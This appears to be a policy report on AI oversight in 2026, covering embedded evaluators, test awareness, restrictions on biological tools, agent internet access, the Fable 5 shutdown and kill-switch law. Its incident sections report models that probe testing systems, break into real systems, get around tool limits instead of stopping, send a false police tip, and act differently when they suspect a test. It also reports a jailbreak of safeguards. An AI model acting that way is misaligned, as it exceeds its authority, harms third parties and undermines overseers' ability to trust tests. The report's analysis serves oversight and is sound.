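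An embedded evaluator is an outside examiner with continuing, employee-like access inside an AI company. In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting such evaluators as part of a wider plan for pacing AI. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started. It also named SecureBio, which works on biological threats, and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators.

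Syzov (2026), in an article for the Ukrainian site InternetUA, describes METR's arrangement with Anthropic. Six METR researchers have Anthropic laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as the company's own risk teams, and Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. METR publishes its own conclusions, and Anthropic has given up the right to block them. The company can still require METR to remove certain information, such as customer data, legal advice and details of how its models are built. METR may tell readers whether it thinks a removal was justified.

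These terms are a clear improvement on those for METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers worked only from the company's own report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing.

With more access, METR could study how fast Anthropic's AI development is moving, which no test of a single model could show. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the speed-up probably comes from AI helping with the research. In its pre-release test of Mythos 5.2, finished on 23 September, METR (2026) had already called the model a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable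 answers. For a broader view of how far AI had automated research at Anthropic, it referred readers to the later assessment, which drew on far more internal information.

However, readers have to take much of that assessment on trust. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. That reason is fair, since publishing a faster way to build AI would defeat the purpose of slowing it down. But for this assessment the company could remove any non-public information, a much broader right than the categories it had announced in October. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, and it listed which kinds of evidence were missing. A government evaluator with secrecy clearance could check the evidence without making it public, but no such arrangement exists yet.

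OpenAI followed on 16 November by making agreements with four outside assessors, including METR, Apollo and Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but considers their access much weaker than what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

### Can insiders be independent?

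Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges argues that rules for financial auditors would disqualify many people with such ties. Gyges also argues that METR is too small for the job and that any authority it has at Anthropic lasts only as long as Anthropic wants.

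The last objection is the most serious. Anthropic likens its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but a bank cannot dismiss its examiners, and the regulator can order the bank to change. METR can only publish its findings, so Anthropic would be free to launch a model even if METR found a serious danger the week before.

METR's conduct so far is some evidence against the charge that it is too friendly. It takes no payment from Anthropic for its pre-release tests, and in November it said publicly that Anthropic's August risk report had understated how much AI was speeding up the company's research. A harder problem is that few people understand frontier models well enough to examine them. Many of them have worked at the leading companies or know people who do, so a strict rule on independence would exclude some of the best examiners. Irene Solaiman, head of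 policy at Hugging Face, says in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access. Examiners' personal ties to a company matter less if a second group can repeat their test and get the same result.

### Models that notice the test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended.

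A model can suspect that it is being tested without acting on the suspicion. Anthropic's own audit of Mythos 5.2 tried to measure whether the model did act on it. An investigator used tools that read the model's internal activity, and a judge then scored how far awareness of the test had shaped what the model did. The judge connected that awareness to a choice in 43% of the transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), cheema objects that the company did not estimate how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. If awareness makes a model more careful in half its tests, its results overstate how safe it is. The results can be trusted, even for a model that always notices the test, if it behaves the same whether or not it suspects one, which cheema calls evaluation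 invariance.

The same uncertainty affects the July incident. Newer Claude models behaved better than Mythos 5 when researchers repeated the test, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from the models' awareness of the test.

Test awareness makes low scores less reliable than high ones. Noticing that a network is simulated does not let a model break into it, so a high score still demonstrates real ability. A low score is less certain, because a model might hold back on purpose. Models can also cheat, so testers have to read what the model did before they count a success. In one test that AISI had accidentally made impossible, the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's testing systems, which set off a security alert.

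Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence of a fault in the model, even if the model believed that nothing was real. A model that behaves well only towards people it thinks are real can still do harm when it is mistaken. Mythos 5, for example, attacked real people after wrongly concluding that they were simulated.

To check whether a model behaves well only because it recognises a test, testers can make their simulations more realistic, or suppress the internal signals linked to test awareness and see whether the model acts differently. Embedded evaluators can also study records of how employees and automated systems use the model in ordinary work, where there is no test to recognise. This requires readable records, and AISI warns that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.

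## Which dangerous tools can be restricted, and at what point?

When testers find a dangerous ability, the developer doesn't have to withhold the whole model. Causing harm with AI usually takes several steps, and developers and governments can restrict any of them. The model must have learned the relevant facts, somebody must have access to it, and it must give a useful answer. An AI agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself using software tools, also needs a connection to whatever it acts on. In some fields, a person must then make something physical.

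| Where the restriction acts | Example | How easily people get round it | Legitimate work it blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | leaving out viruses that infect people | hard with a closed model, easier with an open-weight one | research on those viruses |
| Model | filters that block dangerous answers | easier in biology, where filters can miss new threats | many harmless questions on the same subject |
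| User | checks on identity and employer | hard for outsiders, easy for a trusted insider | work by people without a well-known employer |
| Connections | cutting an agent off from the internet | hard if the barrier is set up correctly | web tasks and realistic tests |
| Physical step | screening orders for DNA | hard at a careful company, easy at a careless one | little, though some orders take longer |

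Biology is the clearest example because restrictions can apply at all five points. Hackers don't need a laboratory, so measures against hacking depend more on vetting users.

### What biological design tools do

Cells build proteins by following instructions in DNA, a molecule that biologists write as a long string of the letters A, C, G and T. The order of the letters determines what a protein is made of, which largely determines its shape and function. Biological design tools are AI models that learn these relationships from large collections of sequences, structures and laboratory results. A scientist can enter a protein's sequence and get a prediction of its shape, or name a property, such as attaching to a tumour cell, and get sequences for proteins that might have it. Some models learn from whole genomes by predicting the next letter of DNA, much as GPT-2 learned to predict the next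 word.

In *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, Zakaria (2026) expects these tools to speed up work on drugs and vaccines by providing insights that once took years of experiments. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI companies, describes a model that produced a new hypothesis about how cancer cells behave. The hypothesis pointed to a possible treatment.

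Carter and Butchello (2026), in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, describe tools that predict how deadly an emerging virus is or how readily it spreads. Vaccine developers need these predictions, but an attacker could use them to design a more harmful variant.

The laboratory stage is a useful place for a restriction because a design is only a computer file until someone makes the molecule and tests it. BlueDot's *How AI could enable catastrophic pandemics* (2025) reports that researchers used AI to generate 16 new viruses, several of them more infectious than the natural ones they started from. The researchers began with about 300 designs to get these 16, all of which infect bacteria, not people. An attacker would have to do the same laboratory work of making and testing designs.

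Chatbots mainly help people who lack training, while design tools mainly extend what trained people can do. AI agents could weaken this distinction by operating a design tool for someone who doesn't know how to use it.

### Which biological tools are the most dangerous?

In September 2025 RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, published the Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools. It rated 57 leading tools and put 13 in the group that most urgently needed action. Eight of those 13 were fully open, so anyone could download them. Bengio and colleagues cite a survey of 375 biological tools in which only 3% had any safeguards.

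The index combines how much a tool's abilities could help with misuse, how mature the tool is and how easily people can get it. *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard*, by Manlangit, Hau Sorensen and colleagues, points out that the index doesn't disclose which tools the researchers assessed. This avoids directing malicious users to the most dangerous tools, but it means a university or funding agency can't use the ranking to decide which tools to restrict. The researchers published their scoring method, so developers can apply it to their own work. RAND has since followed the index with its *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*.

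Many academic developers don't have the biosecurity expertise for a full assessment. Carter and Butchello, writing for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, offer them a simpler guide. A developer first asks how much the tool could help with each harmful use on a list. The risk is higher if the tool is trained on new, non-public laboratory data, produces working designs unlike anything in nature, or works across many kinds of organism.

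### Leaving virus data out of training

NTI's *Developing Guardrails for AI Biodesign Tools* (2024) suggested that leaving viruses and toxins out of a tool's training data might prevent it from generating dangerous designs. The Arc Institute, a non-profit laboratory, tried this with Evo 2, a genome model published in 2025. It left out viruses that infect people, animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells. As a result, Evo 2 is poor at predicting anything about those viruses, which also makes it less useful to people developing vaccines against them. But Arc published the model's weights, and outside researchers have found that further training can restore part of the missing ability.

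The same approach has had encouraging results with language models. Researchers from the non-profit EleutherAI and Britain's AISI removed text related to biological threats before training models with 6.9 billion parameters, then tried to teach them the missing material. The filtering remained effective through up to 10,000 steps of this extra training, on 300 million tokens of text, and the models' performance on unrelated tasks did not decline. But the models could still use dangerous information supplied by a user.

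Much existing pathogen data is already public, so restrictions may achieve more with data that laboratories have yet to produce. Carter and Butchello describe data as a key bottleneck, especially for tools that deal with pathogens. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) compares their plan with a policy paper in *Science* on controlling the data. One proposal for data controls would sort pathogen data into five levels by how much each type would add to a model's dangerous abilities, and restrict the higher levels more tightly.

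Leaving data out is an awkward temporary measure because a developer has to do it before training begins and can lift it only by training the model again. The developer could instead train a second version on the complete data and offer it only to vetted scientists.

### Filters and checks on users

Filters let a developer keep a capable model available and block only some of its answers. Biology filters tend to block too much, as Fable 5's did. Users also may not know about every restriction. Two days after Fable 5's launch, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported that Anthropic had apologised for hidden limits on the model and said it had "made the wrong tradeoff".

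Biological filters can also block too little. *Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) argues that filters miss new threats because nobody can yet reliably predict what an unfamiliar sequence will do. It proposes checking the scientist as well, with three levels of control modelled on banks' checks against money laundering.

Carter and Butchello have worked out in more detail how such checks could apply to design tools. Under their scheme, which they call managed access, the requirements depend on how dangerous the tool is and on whether users download the model or send requests to a copy the developer runs.

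| Risk level | Example of a tool | Who may download it | Who may use a hosted copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | everyone | everyone |
| 2, low | learned from many kinds of organism, but nobody has tested its designs in a laboratory | people with a confirmed identity and affiliation | everyone |
| 3, medium | designs variants of a virus used in gene therapy | the same people, if they have a reason to use it | people with a confirmed identity and affiliation |
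| 4, high | learned from dangerous pathogens and from laboratory results on their variants | the same people, if a specific project requires it | the same people, if they have a reason to use it |

At level 2, a developer might only confirm an email address and an employer. At level 3, it would check a government ID or speak to the applicant, and look for publications or other links to the scientific community. At level 4, it would also examine the project, for instance by reading a grant document or contacting a colleague. A hosted copy has lighter requirements because the developer can watch for unusual requests and keep its safeguards in place. Even basic checks can make it harder for AI agents to use the tool unsupervised.

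Some companies already give different users different levels of access. Anyone can use a version of AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's model for predicting protein structures, through the company's service, but only users with an academic or other non-commercial affiliation can download the weights. This shows that tiered access is practical, but not how well it prevents misuse, because the company also has commercial reasons for the arrangement.

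The checks tend to favour people at rich, established institutions. Several experts interviewed by Carter and Butchello wanted flexible criteria for scientists at newer or poorer institutions, particularly in the Global South, and one wanted a person to make the decisions instead of an automated system. Small laboratories may also struggle to run the checks for years as their staff change. Carter and Butchello therefore recommend shared platforms, and want funders to provide cheap or free computing for hosted tools. More scientists could use a hosted tool than an open one, because they wouldn't need their own hardware or as much technical skill.

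Managed access is weakest against insiders. The FBI concluded that a scientist at an army biodefence laboratory sent the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001. That scientist would have passed any of these checks. Records of how people use a tool might reveal such a person, but only if someone reads them.

### Screening DNA orders

A biologist who needs a piece of DNA usually orders it from a company by sending the sequence. A company that screens its orders compares the sequence with a database of dangerous ones and checks who the customer is. For a harmless sequence, it may only confirm the customer's affiliation. If the sequence resembles part of a pathogen or toxin, an employee looks more closely and may ask for proof that the institution is legitimate and signed approval from its biosafety officer. These checks are stricter than those Carter and Butchello propose for even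 the most dangerous design tools, because the company supplies physical DNA.

Screening DNA orders affects few customers, since few orders resemble anything dangerous. However, AI can design proteins that work like a known toxin but have an unfamiliar sequence, which makes them harder to detect. In a 2025 study in *Science*, a team led by Microsoft generated more than 70,000 variants of 72 harmful proteins on computers, without making any of them, and ran them through several companies' screening software. The software missed many of the variants. After updates, it caught on average about 97% of those that seemed most likely to work. The team restricted its most sensitive data and methods to vetted researchers.

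Good software helps only if companies use it carefully. In an FBI-approved test published in 2024, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology placed orders with 38 companies for DNA that should have aroused suspicion, and 36 filled them. The two studies measured different things, but together they suggest that inconsistent practice is a bigger weakness than the software.

NTI is trying to connect design tools with DNA companies, according to Yassif, who works on biosecurity there. It is developing a standard way to record what an AI-designed sequence is supposed to do, so that a company can judge an order by more than its resemblance to known threats. This could help companies clear harmless orders faster, but someone with bad intentions has no reason to supply an honest record.

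Governments have been slow to make screening universal. A 2024 American framework required researchers with federal funding to buy synthetic DNA only from companies that screen. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days, but they missed the deadline and had not published a replacement by early 2026. Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar then introduced a bill to make screening compulsory for companies that sell synthetic DNA. Under British guidance from October 2024, DNA companies and makers of desktop DNA printers should screen sequences and customers, but compliance is voluntary. The European Commission proposed compulsory screening in its Biotech Act in December 2025, but the act needs approval from the European Parliament and the member states.

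When rules are voluntary, careful companies pay for experts and sometimes lose orders, while careless ones save money and attract the customers others turn away. Making the rules mandatory would remove that advantage within one country, but buyers could still order from abroad, so the large producing countries would need similar rules.

### What AI agents can reach

A developer can limit an agent to approved websites, block particular actions or cut it off from the internet. When Mythos 5 acted against real people in July 2026, hacking tests run by Britain's AISI included internet access by default. Anthropic says they no longer include it by default.

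Anthropic had similar trouble with other tests. In reports of 30 July and 9 September, it disclosed four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during hacking tests, after a faulty set-up gave the models internet access. The company paused some training and moved staff to other work. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), each reassigned team had to meet security criteria before returning to its previous role. The News International's *Anthropic resumes external AI model testing after security breach incidents* (2026) reports that Anthropic also paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models for about a month.

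During this period Anthropic built a narrower safeguard, which *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes as a classifier that detects when a model tries to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. This kind of safeguard lets testing continue, but it has to recognise the harmful action in time.

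A set of milder incidents during ordinary work prompted the broader restriction in October. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts them into four types. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data that required a token or a fee, and got around limits on its tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state or local agencies in the United States. Fortune reported in October that, in one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders.

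*Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), a Korean summary of the report, says the detailed examples came from harmless tasks such as searching the web, analysing scientific data and filling in forms. When Claude couldn't finish a task as instructed, it usually worked around the obstacle instead of stopping. Anthropic thought clearer instructions about what Claude was allowed to do might have prevented some of the incidents. But people give agents ambiguous tasks every day, so careful wording in tests wouldn't solve the problem for customers.

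Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal, but turned off live internet access in all its internal evaluations. Europa Press' *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (2026) reports that the suspension will last until the company can guarantee control of its agents. As of early December, Anthropic doesn't appear to have announced that it had restored access or published an estimate of the suspension's cost. It released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November, so the suspension did not stop its work.

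The main drawback is probably that the tests can reveal less. Evaluators can use saved copies of websites, but a copy doesn't respond as the real site would, so a model may detect that it is being tested. Customers can still let Claude browse the live web, so a fault that a realistic test would have revealed may first appear in their work.

In biology, agents could soon have access to laboratory robots as well as websites. Carter and Butchello want additional oversight wherever a design tool is connected to such robots. A laboratory could, for example, let an agent propose experiments but require a person to approve each one and place any order for DNA. That would slow automated research somewhat but keep one dangerous step under human control.

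### Delaying open-weight release

Filters, user checks and limits on what an agent can connect to work only while the developer controls the model, so they stop working once the developer publishes the weights. Screening DNA orders still works after that, because even someone with a perfect design needs the DNA itself. Hacking has no equivalent last step at which an attacker could be stopped.

The case for delay is that nobody can recall published weights if a model proves dangerous, whereas waiting three months to release a harmless model only deprives users of it for that time. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) recommends that, where harm could be widespread and hard to reverse, developers set capability thresholds in advance and test for dangerous abilities before they deploy a model.

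In the summer of 2025, OpenAI postponed the release of its gpt-oss models for more safety tests. It trained the larger model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, to estimate what a malicious user could achieve with the weights. The resulting model was less capable than OpenAI's own closed model o3, and in biology only slightly more capable than existing open models. OpenAI published the weights in August. The delay is easier to defend than an open-ended one because it lasted only weeks and the tests addressed a specific question.

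Delaying a model's release achieves nothing once an equivalent is available to download. Any threshold for delay should therefore apply to what the model would add to the capabilities of existing open models, measured with its safeguards removed. The threshold will rise as open models improve. Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, raised the level of hacking ability at which a delay would still be useful.

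Many researchers oppose such delays because they need the weights to study a model's internal workings, test whether its safeguards survive retraining and repeat each other's experiments on exactly the same model. A company can change or withdraw a hosted model halfway through a study. In 2024, the US government's telecommunications agency, the NTIA, concluded that there was too little evidence to justify restricting open weights and recommended monitoring the risks instead. Models have become far more capable since then, so that judgement needs revisiting, but evidence is still needed before restricting publication.

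Smaller countries have a different objection. Most can't afford to train a frontier model. With open weights, they can run one on their own machines, adapt it to local languages and keep medical or government data at home. They also don't have to rely on a foreign company or government to keep the service running, a dependence that the US order of June 2026 made a practical concern. A delay imposed by the leading countries would therefore hurt smaller countries most, because they have the fewest alternatives.

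Some of those countries may also be the least prepared for misuse. Qiao and colleagues assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements in several areas, including open-source AI governance and incident reporting. A hospital without security staff can be harmed by an early release even if its country benefits from open models overall.

Early access for vetted researchers and governments would partly answer both objections. Carter and Butchello would let some users download even high-risk biological tools under a licence that forbids sharing them, or work with the weights on protected machines that prevent copying. Protected machines are safer because downloaded weights can leak. In 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted them publicly online.

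## Can a government order a released model withdrawn?

In June 2026 the US government caused Anthropic to take two models offline worldwide, three days after their launch. Officials used export law, which they had apparently never applied to a specific AI model before. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, this was the first time government intervention had led a company to suspend general access to a model.

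### From launch to return

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to vetted defenders on Tuesday 9 June. American officials had helped test Fable 5, and a person close to the company told Reuters that the officials had approved its release, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a way round Fable 5's safeguards, and the government learned of it.

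The government and Anthropic disagree about what happened next. In Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026), an official said the administration had asked Anthropic to pause the models, without success. The official wanted them locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems, possibly within a few weeks. According to law professor Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said Anthropic had refused to fix the weakness or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) called the dispute a misunderstanding and said officials had given the company only verbal evidence of a narrow problem.

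At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. From then on, it needed a licence to give any foreign national, including its own employees, access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, in the United States or abroad. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so within hours it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that Lutnick did not order a general shutdown.

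Company staff and officials then met or talked almost daily. On 14 June more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions. On 18 June four members of the House, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions about the evidence and the legal basis. A customer sued on 23 June.

On 26 June Lutnick let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again, including their foreign employees, and restored access for Anthropic's foreign employees too. Quartz put the number at roughly 100 companies and federal agencies. Fable 5 stayed blocked even though it had more safeguards, presumably because the government could choose who used Mythos 5. *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (Axios, 2026) quotes Lutnick as reserving the right to change the list "at any time". The government lifted the controls on both models on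 30 June, and Anthropic restored access on 1 July, 19 days after the shutdown.

### How serious was the finding?

Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities. It also reports that every model Anthropic tested, even its small, older Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. If that is right, attackers could still use other models to do everything Amazon's researchers had shown Fable 5 could do, even after it was withdrawn.

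Sacks gave a far graver assessment, saying the bypass made a cyber weapon operable, but the government has not published evidence for it. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs US export controls, told a House committee in July that officials had evaluated the risks themselves, and he pointed to the testing institute CAISI (S&P Global, 2026). According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If Anthropic's summary of CAISI's view is accurate, it is hard to see why an emergency order was needed.

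The government's best defence is that nobody could be sure on 12 June what else the bypass could unlock. A technique that unlocks one harmless task might, with some changes, unlock a dangerous one. Anthropic itself expects somebody to find a universal jailbreak eventually. But officials had less drastic ways to find out, such as giving Anthropic the report and a deadline of a few days. Whether they tried is disputed.

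### What each side agreed

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The company promised to give officials earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, tell them quickly about serious jailbreaks, provide staff and computing power for joint research, and help write a voluntary standard for the industry.

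In return, the government lifted the controls. Lutnick said publicly that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. But ten days before the order, the president had disclaimed any mandatory approval of new models. Neither side announced criteria for when the government would act again.

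Anthropic began drafting a scale for scoring jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. They proposed to score a jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to turn into a real attack, and how easy it is to discover. Amazon's finding would score low on the first measure if Anthropic's comparison with other models is sound. A scale like this would have given both sides something specific to argue about in June, but it isn't binding, and the companies writing it have an interest in lenient scores.

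### What customers, defenders and allies lost

Many businesses had connected Fable 5 to their own software, and some systems switched to the newest model automatically. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised businesses to find and reroute every connection and check which foreign employees had been using the models. Once Fable 5 returned, some users complained that it refused basic biology questions and sent more coding work to the weaker Opus 4.8.

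Defenders lost access to Mythos 5 for at least two weeks of the adaptation window. A security researcher quoted in R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* said the government had scored "an own goal" if its aim was national defence.

Allied governments and companies lost access along with everyone else. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, warned that a country dependent on foreign technology "can be unplugged overnight". Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* notes that the June order cut allies off from an AI system they depended on only a week after a presidential memorandum had told American security agencies to make sure no supplier could do that to them.

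Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*, thinks the order may have reflected a real security concern and rejects the idea that Washington deliberately used a kill switch against Europe. That seems right about the motive, since the shutdown also affected Americans. But a foreign buyer still has to plan for losing access, whatever the reason. William Reinsch, who once ran US export controls, warns in CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* that overly strict controls lead buyers to choose or build foreign alternatives, as happened with night-vision equipment and commercial satellites.

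### Why export law fits the purpose badly

Export law lets the Commerce Department require a licence before anyone sends sensitive goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. It also covers "deemed exports", where releasing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country.

Officials can use an "is informed" letter to impose a licence requirement on one company immediately and privately, without first publishing a rule for comment. They had already used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two powers that Lutnick cited. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other applies when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services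 in certain countries, including China and Russia.

Using a hosted model probably doesn't count as an export. As Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains, the user sends a prompt and receives an answer, but never sees the model's weights or code. The Commerce Department wrote in 2016 that potential access to a technology does not count as releasing it. In three opinions between 2009 and 2014, it had advised companies that remote use of cloud software was not an export. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, which suggests its members thought existing law did not cover it.

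The government could answer that a heavy user can copy part of a model's ability through distillation. The *Harvard Law Review* essay compares this with ordinary software, whose source code an expert can laboriously reconstruct from the version that runs on a computer. Giving a foreigner in the United States that running version is still not a deemed export. Rozenshtein also considers whether a dangerous answer, such as code for an attack, might itself be controlled technology. This argument is more plausible, but it would justify blocking only those answers. To justify banning all foreign use, officials would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not block them.

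The military-intelligence power is tied to particular countries, but Lutnick applied it to every foreigner, which Mayer Brown calls unprecedented. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), the four House members asked whether the department had followed the consultation and public-notice process that comes with the emerging-technology power. Kessler later testified that other agencies had not formally reviewed the letter and that the law did not require them to.

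Even if the order was lawful, it targeted the wrong group. Anyone could misuse a way around a model's safeguards, but export law restricts only foreigners' access. If Anthropic had been able to check its users' nationality, it could have obeyed the order in full and still left the same weakness open to American criminals. Rozenshtein adds that barring foreign employees could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. The order worked as a recall only because Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign, and a company with better identity checks might not have to shut anything down.

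Mayer Brown suggests that officials could instead publish a control describing the technical features that concern them, so that every developer would know what was restricted. This would be fairer, but it would still apply only to foreigners. The customer that sued, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, argued that the order exceeded the department's authority. The government lifted the controls a week later, which gave the court less reason to decide the case.

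### The European power to recall a model

The EU AI Act explicitly allows the European Commission to ask the developer of a general-purpose model to restrict the model's availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission can also demand access to the model, have independent experts evaluate it and require the developer to reduce its risks. It can fine developers that do not comply. The Commission has had these powers since 2 August 2026.

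The European Commission's *Article 93* leaves a lot to judgement. The Commission needs a "serious and substantiated concern" from an evaluation before it can require steps against a systemic risk, but a recall only has to be "necessary and appropriate". A recall would probably come last. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) reports that the EU's AI Office prefers to start with technical discussions and use its formal powers if those fail. The developer can also offer its own commitments.

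This gives a company time to answer the evidence, which Anthropic says it did not get in June, but it is also likely to be slow. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* finds that when the Commission began enforcing the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, it opened cases within months but imposed no fines in those early cases during the first year. An emergency might be over by then. A European recall would also leave a hosted model running elsewhere, where attackers could use it against European targets.

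### The proposed AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a Democrat who had signed the letter to Lutnick, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill in the House on 23 July that would give the US government an explicit shutdown power. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would cover an AI system if it took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, and if the company offers it to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Covered companies would have to be able to stop the system, cut off particular users and shut it down completely.

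The Department of Homeland Security could issue an order only after a "covered incident" outside structured testing. There are four kinds:

- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- It conceals an ability, intention or action from the mechanisms for monitoring it or shutting it down.
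- It escapes control by pursuing a goal its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing its own safety restrictions or gaining unauthorised access to its own weights.

The Secretary of Homeland Security would consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence before issuing an order. The order would have to be proportionate to the incident, so officials might suspend only some accounts. The company would have to preserve the weights and records, warn users where practicable and confirm that it had complied, which the department would check. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day.

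The bill also lets the company challenge an order. The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order would stay in force during the reconsideration. If the Secretary didn't answer within five days, the request would count as refused. The company could also challenge the order in a federal appeals court within 60 days. Congress would receive a report explaining the order. The bill sets no date on which an order expires.

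| | Export letter of June 2026 | EU AI Act | AI Kill Switch Act (proposed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground for acting | risk that foreign military intelligence gets the model | recall is "necessary and appropriate" | one of four kinds of incident |
| Who decides | Commerce Department | European Commission | Homeland Security, after consulting two other officials |
| Who loses access | foreign nationals | users in the EU | whoever the order specifies |
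| Likely speed | hours | months, if talks come first | hours or days after officials confirm an incident |

The bill would probably not have allowed the June order. Amazon's researchers got round a safeguard, but nobody reported that Fable 5 had resisted a shutdown, hidden anything or caused damage on the scale the bill requires. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill might not cover the break-in at Hugging Face either, because that began during an internal test and involved a model OpenAI had not released. Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, but the published draft is dated 13 July, more than a week before the disclosure.

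The revenue test has a similar gap. Read literally, it would exempt a new model in its first months, when its dangers are least understood, because the model earned nothing in the previous year. Homeland Security could close the gap, since the bill requires it to update the definitions within 90 days of enactment and every year afterwards.

*What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (Giella, 2026) reports that Bill Gates objects that AI systems cannot yet seize computers and prevent people from shutting them down, and that he would prefer mandatory monitoring. Anthropic's shutdown within hours supports Gates's technical point. It also suggests that the bill's legal procedure is its more useful part, because the United States can already force a shutdown but has no good rules for doing so.

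At the end of November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in January. If that fails, he can reintroduce it as a member of the Democratic leadership in a House that Democrats will control. In September the Senate blocked a related bill from Republican John Kennedy that would have required developers to give people a way to shut down their systems in an emergency.

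### What a withdrawal cannot reach

Switching off a hosted model stops all new use, and the developer can then repair the safeguards and restore access, as Anthropic did. But a shutdown does not recover exploits the model has already written for attackers or answers that competitors have already collected for distillation. It also does not disable stolen copies of the weights.

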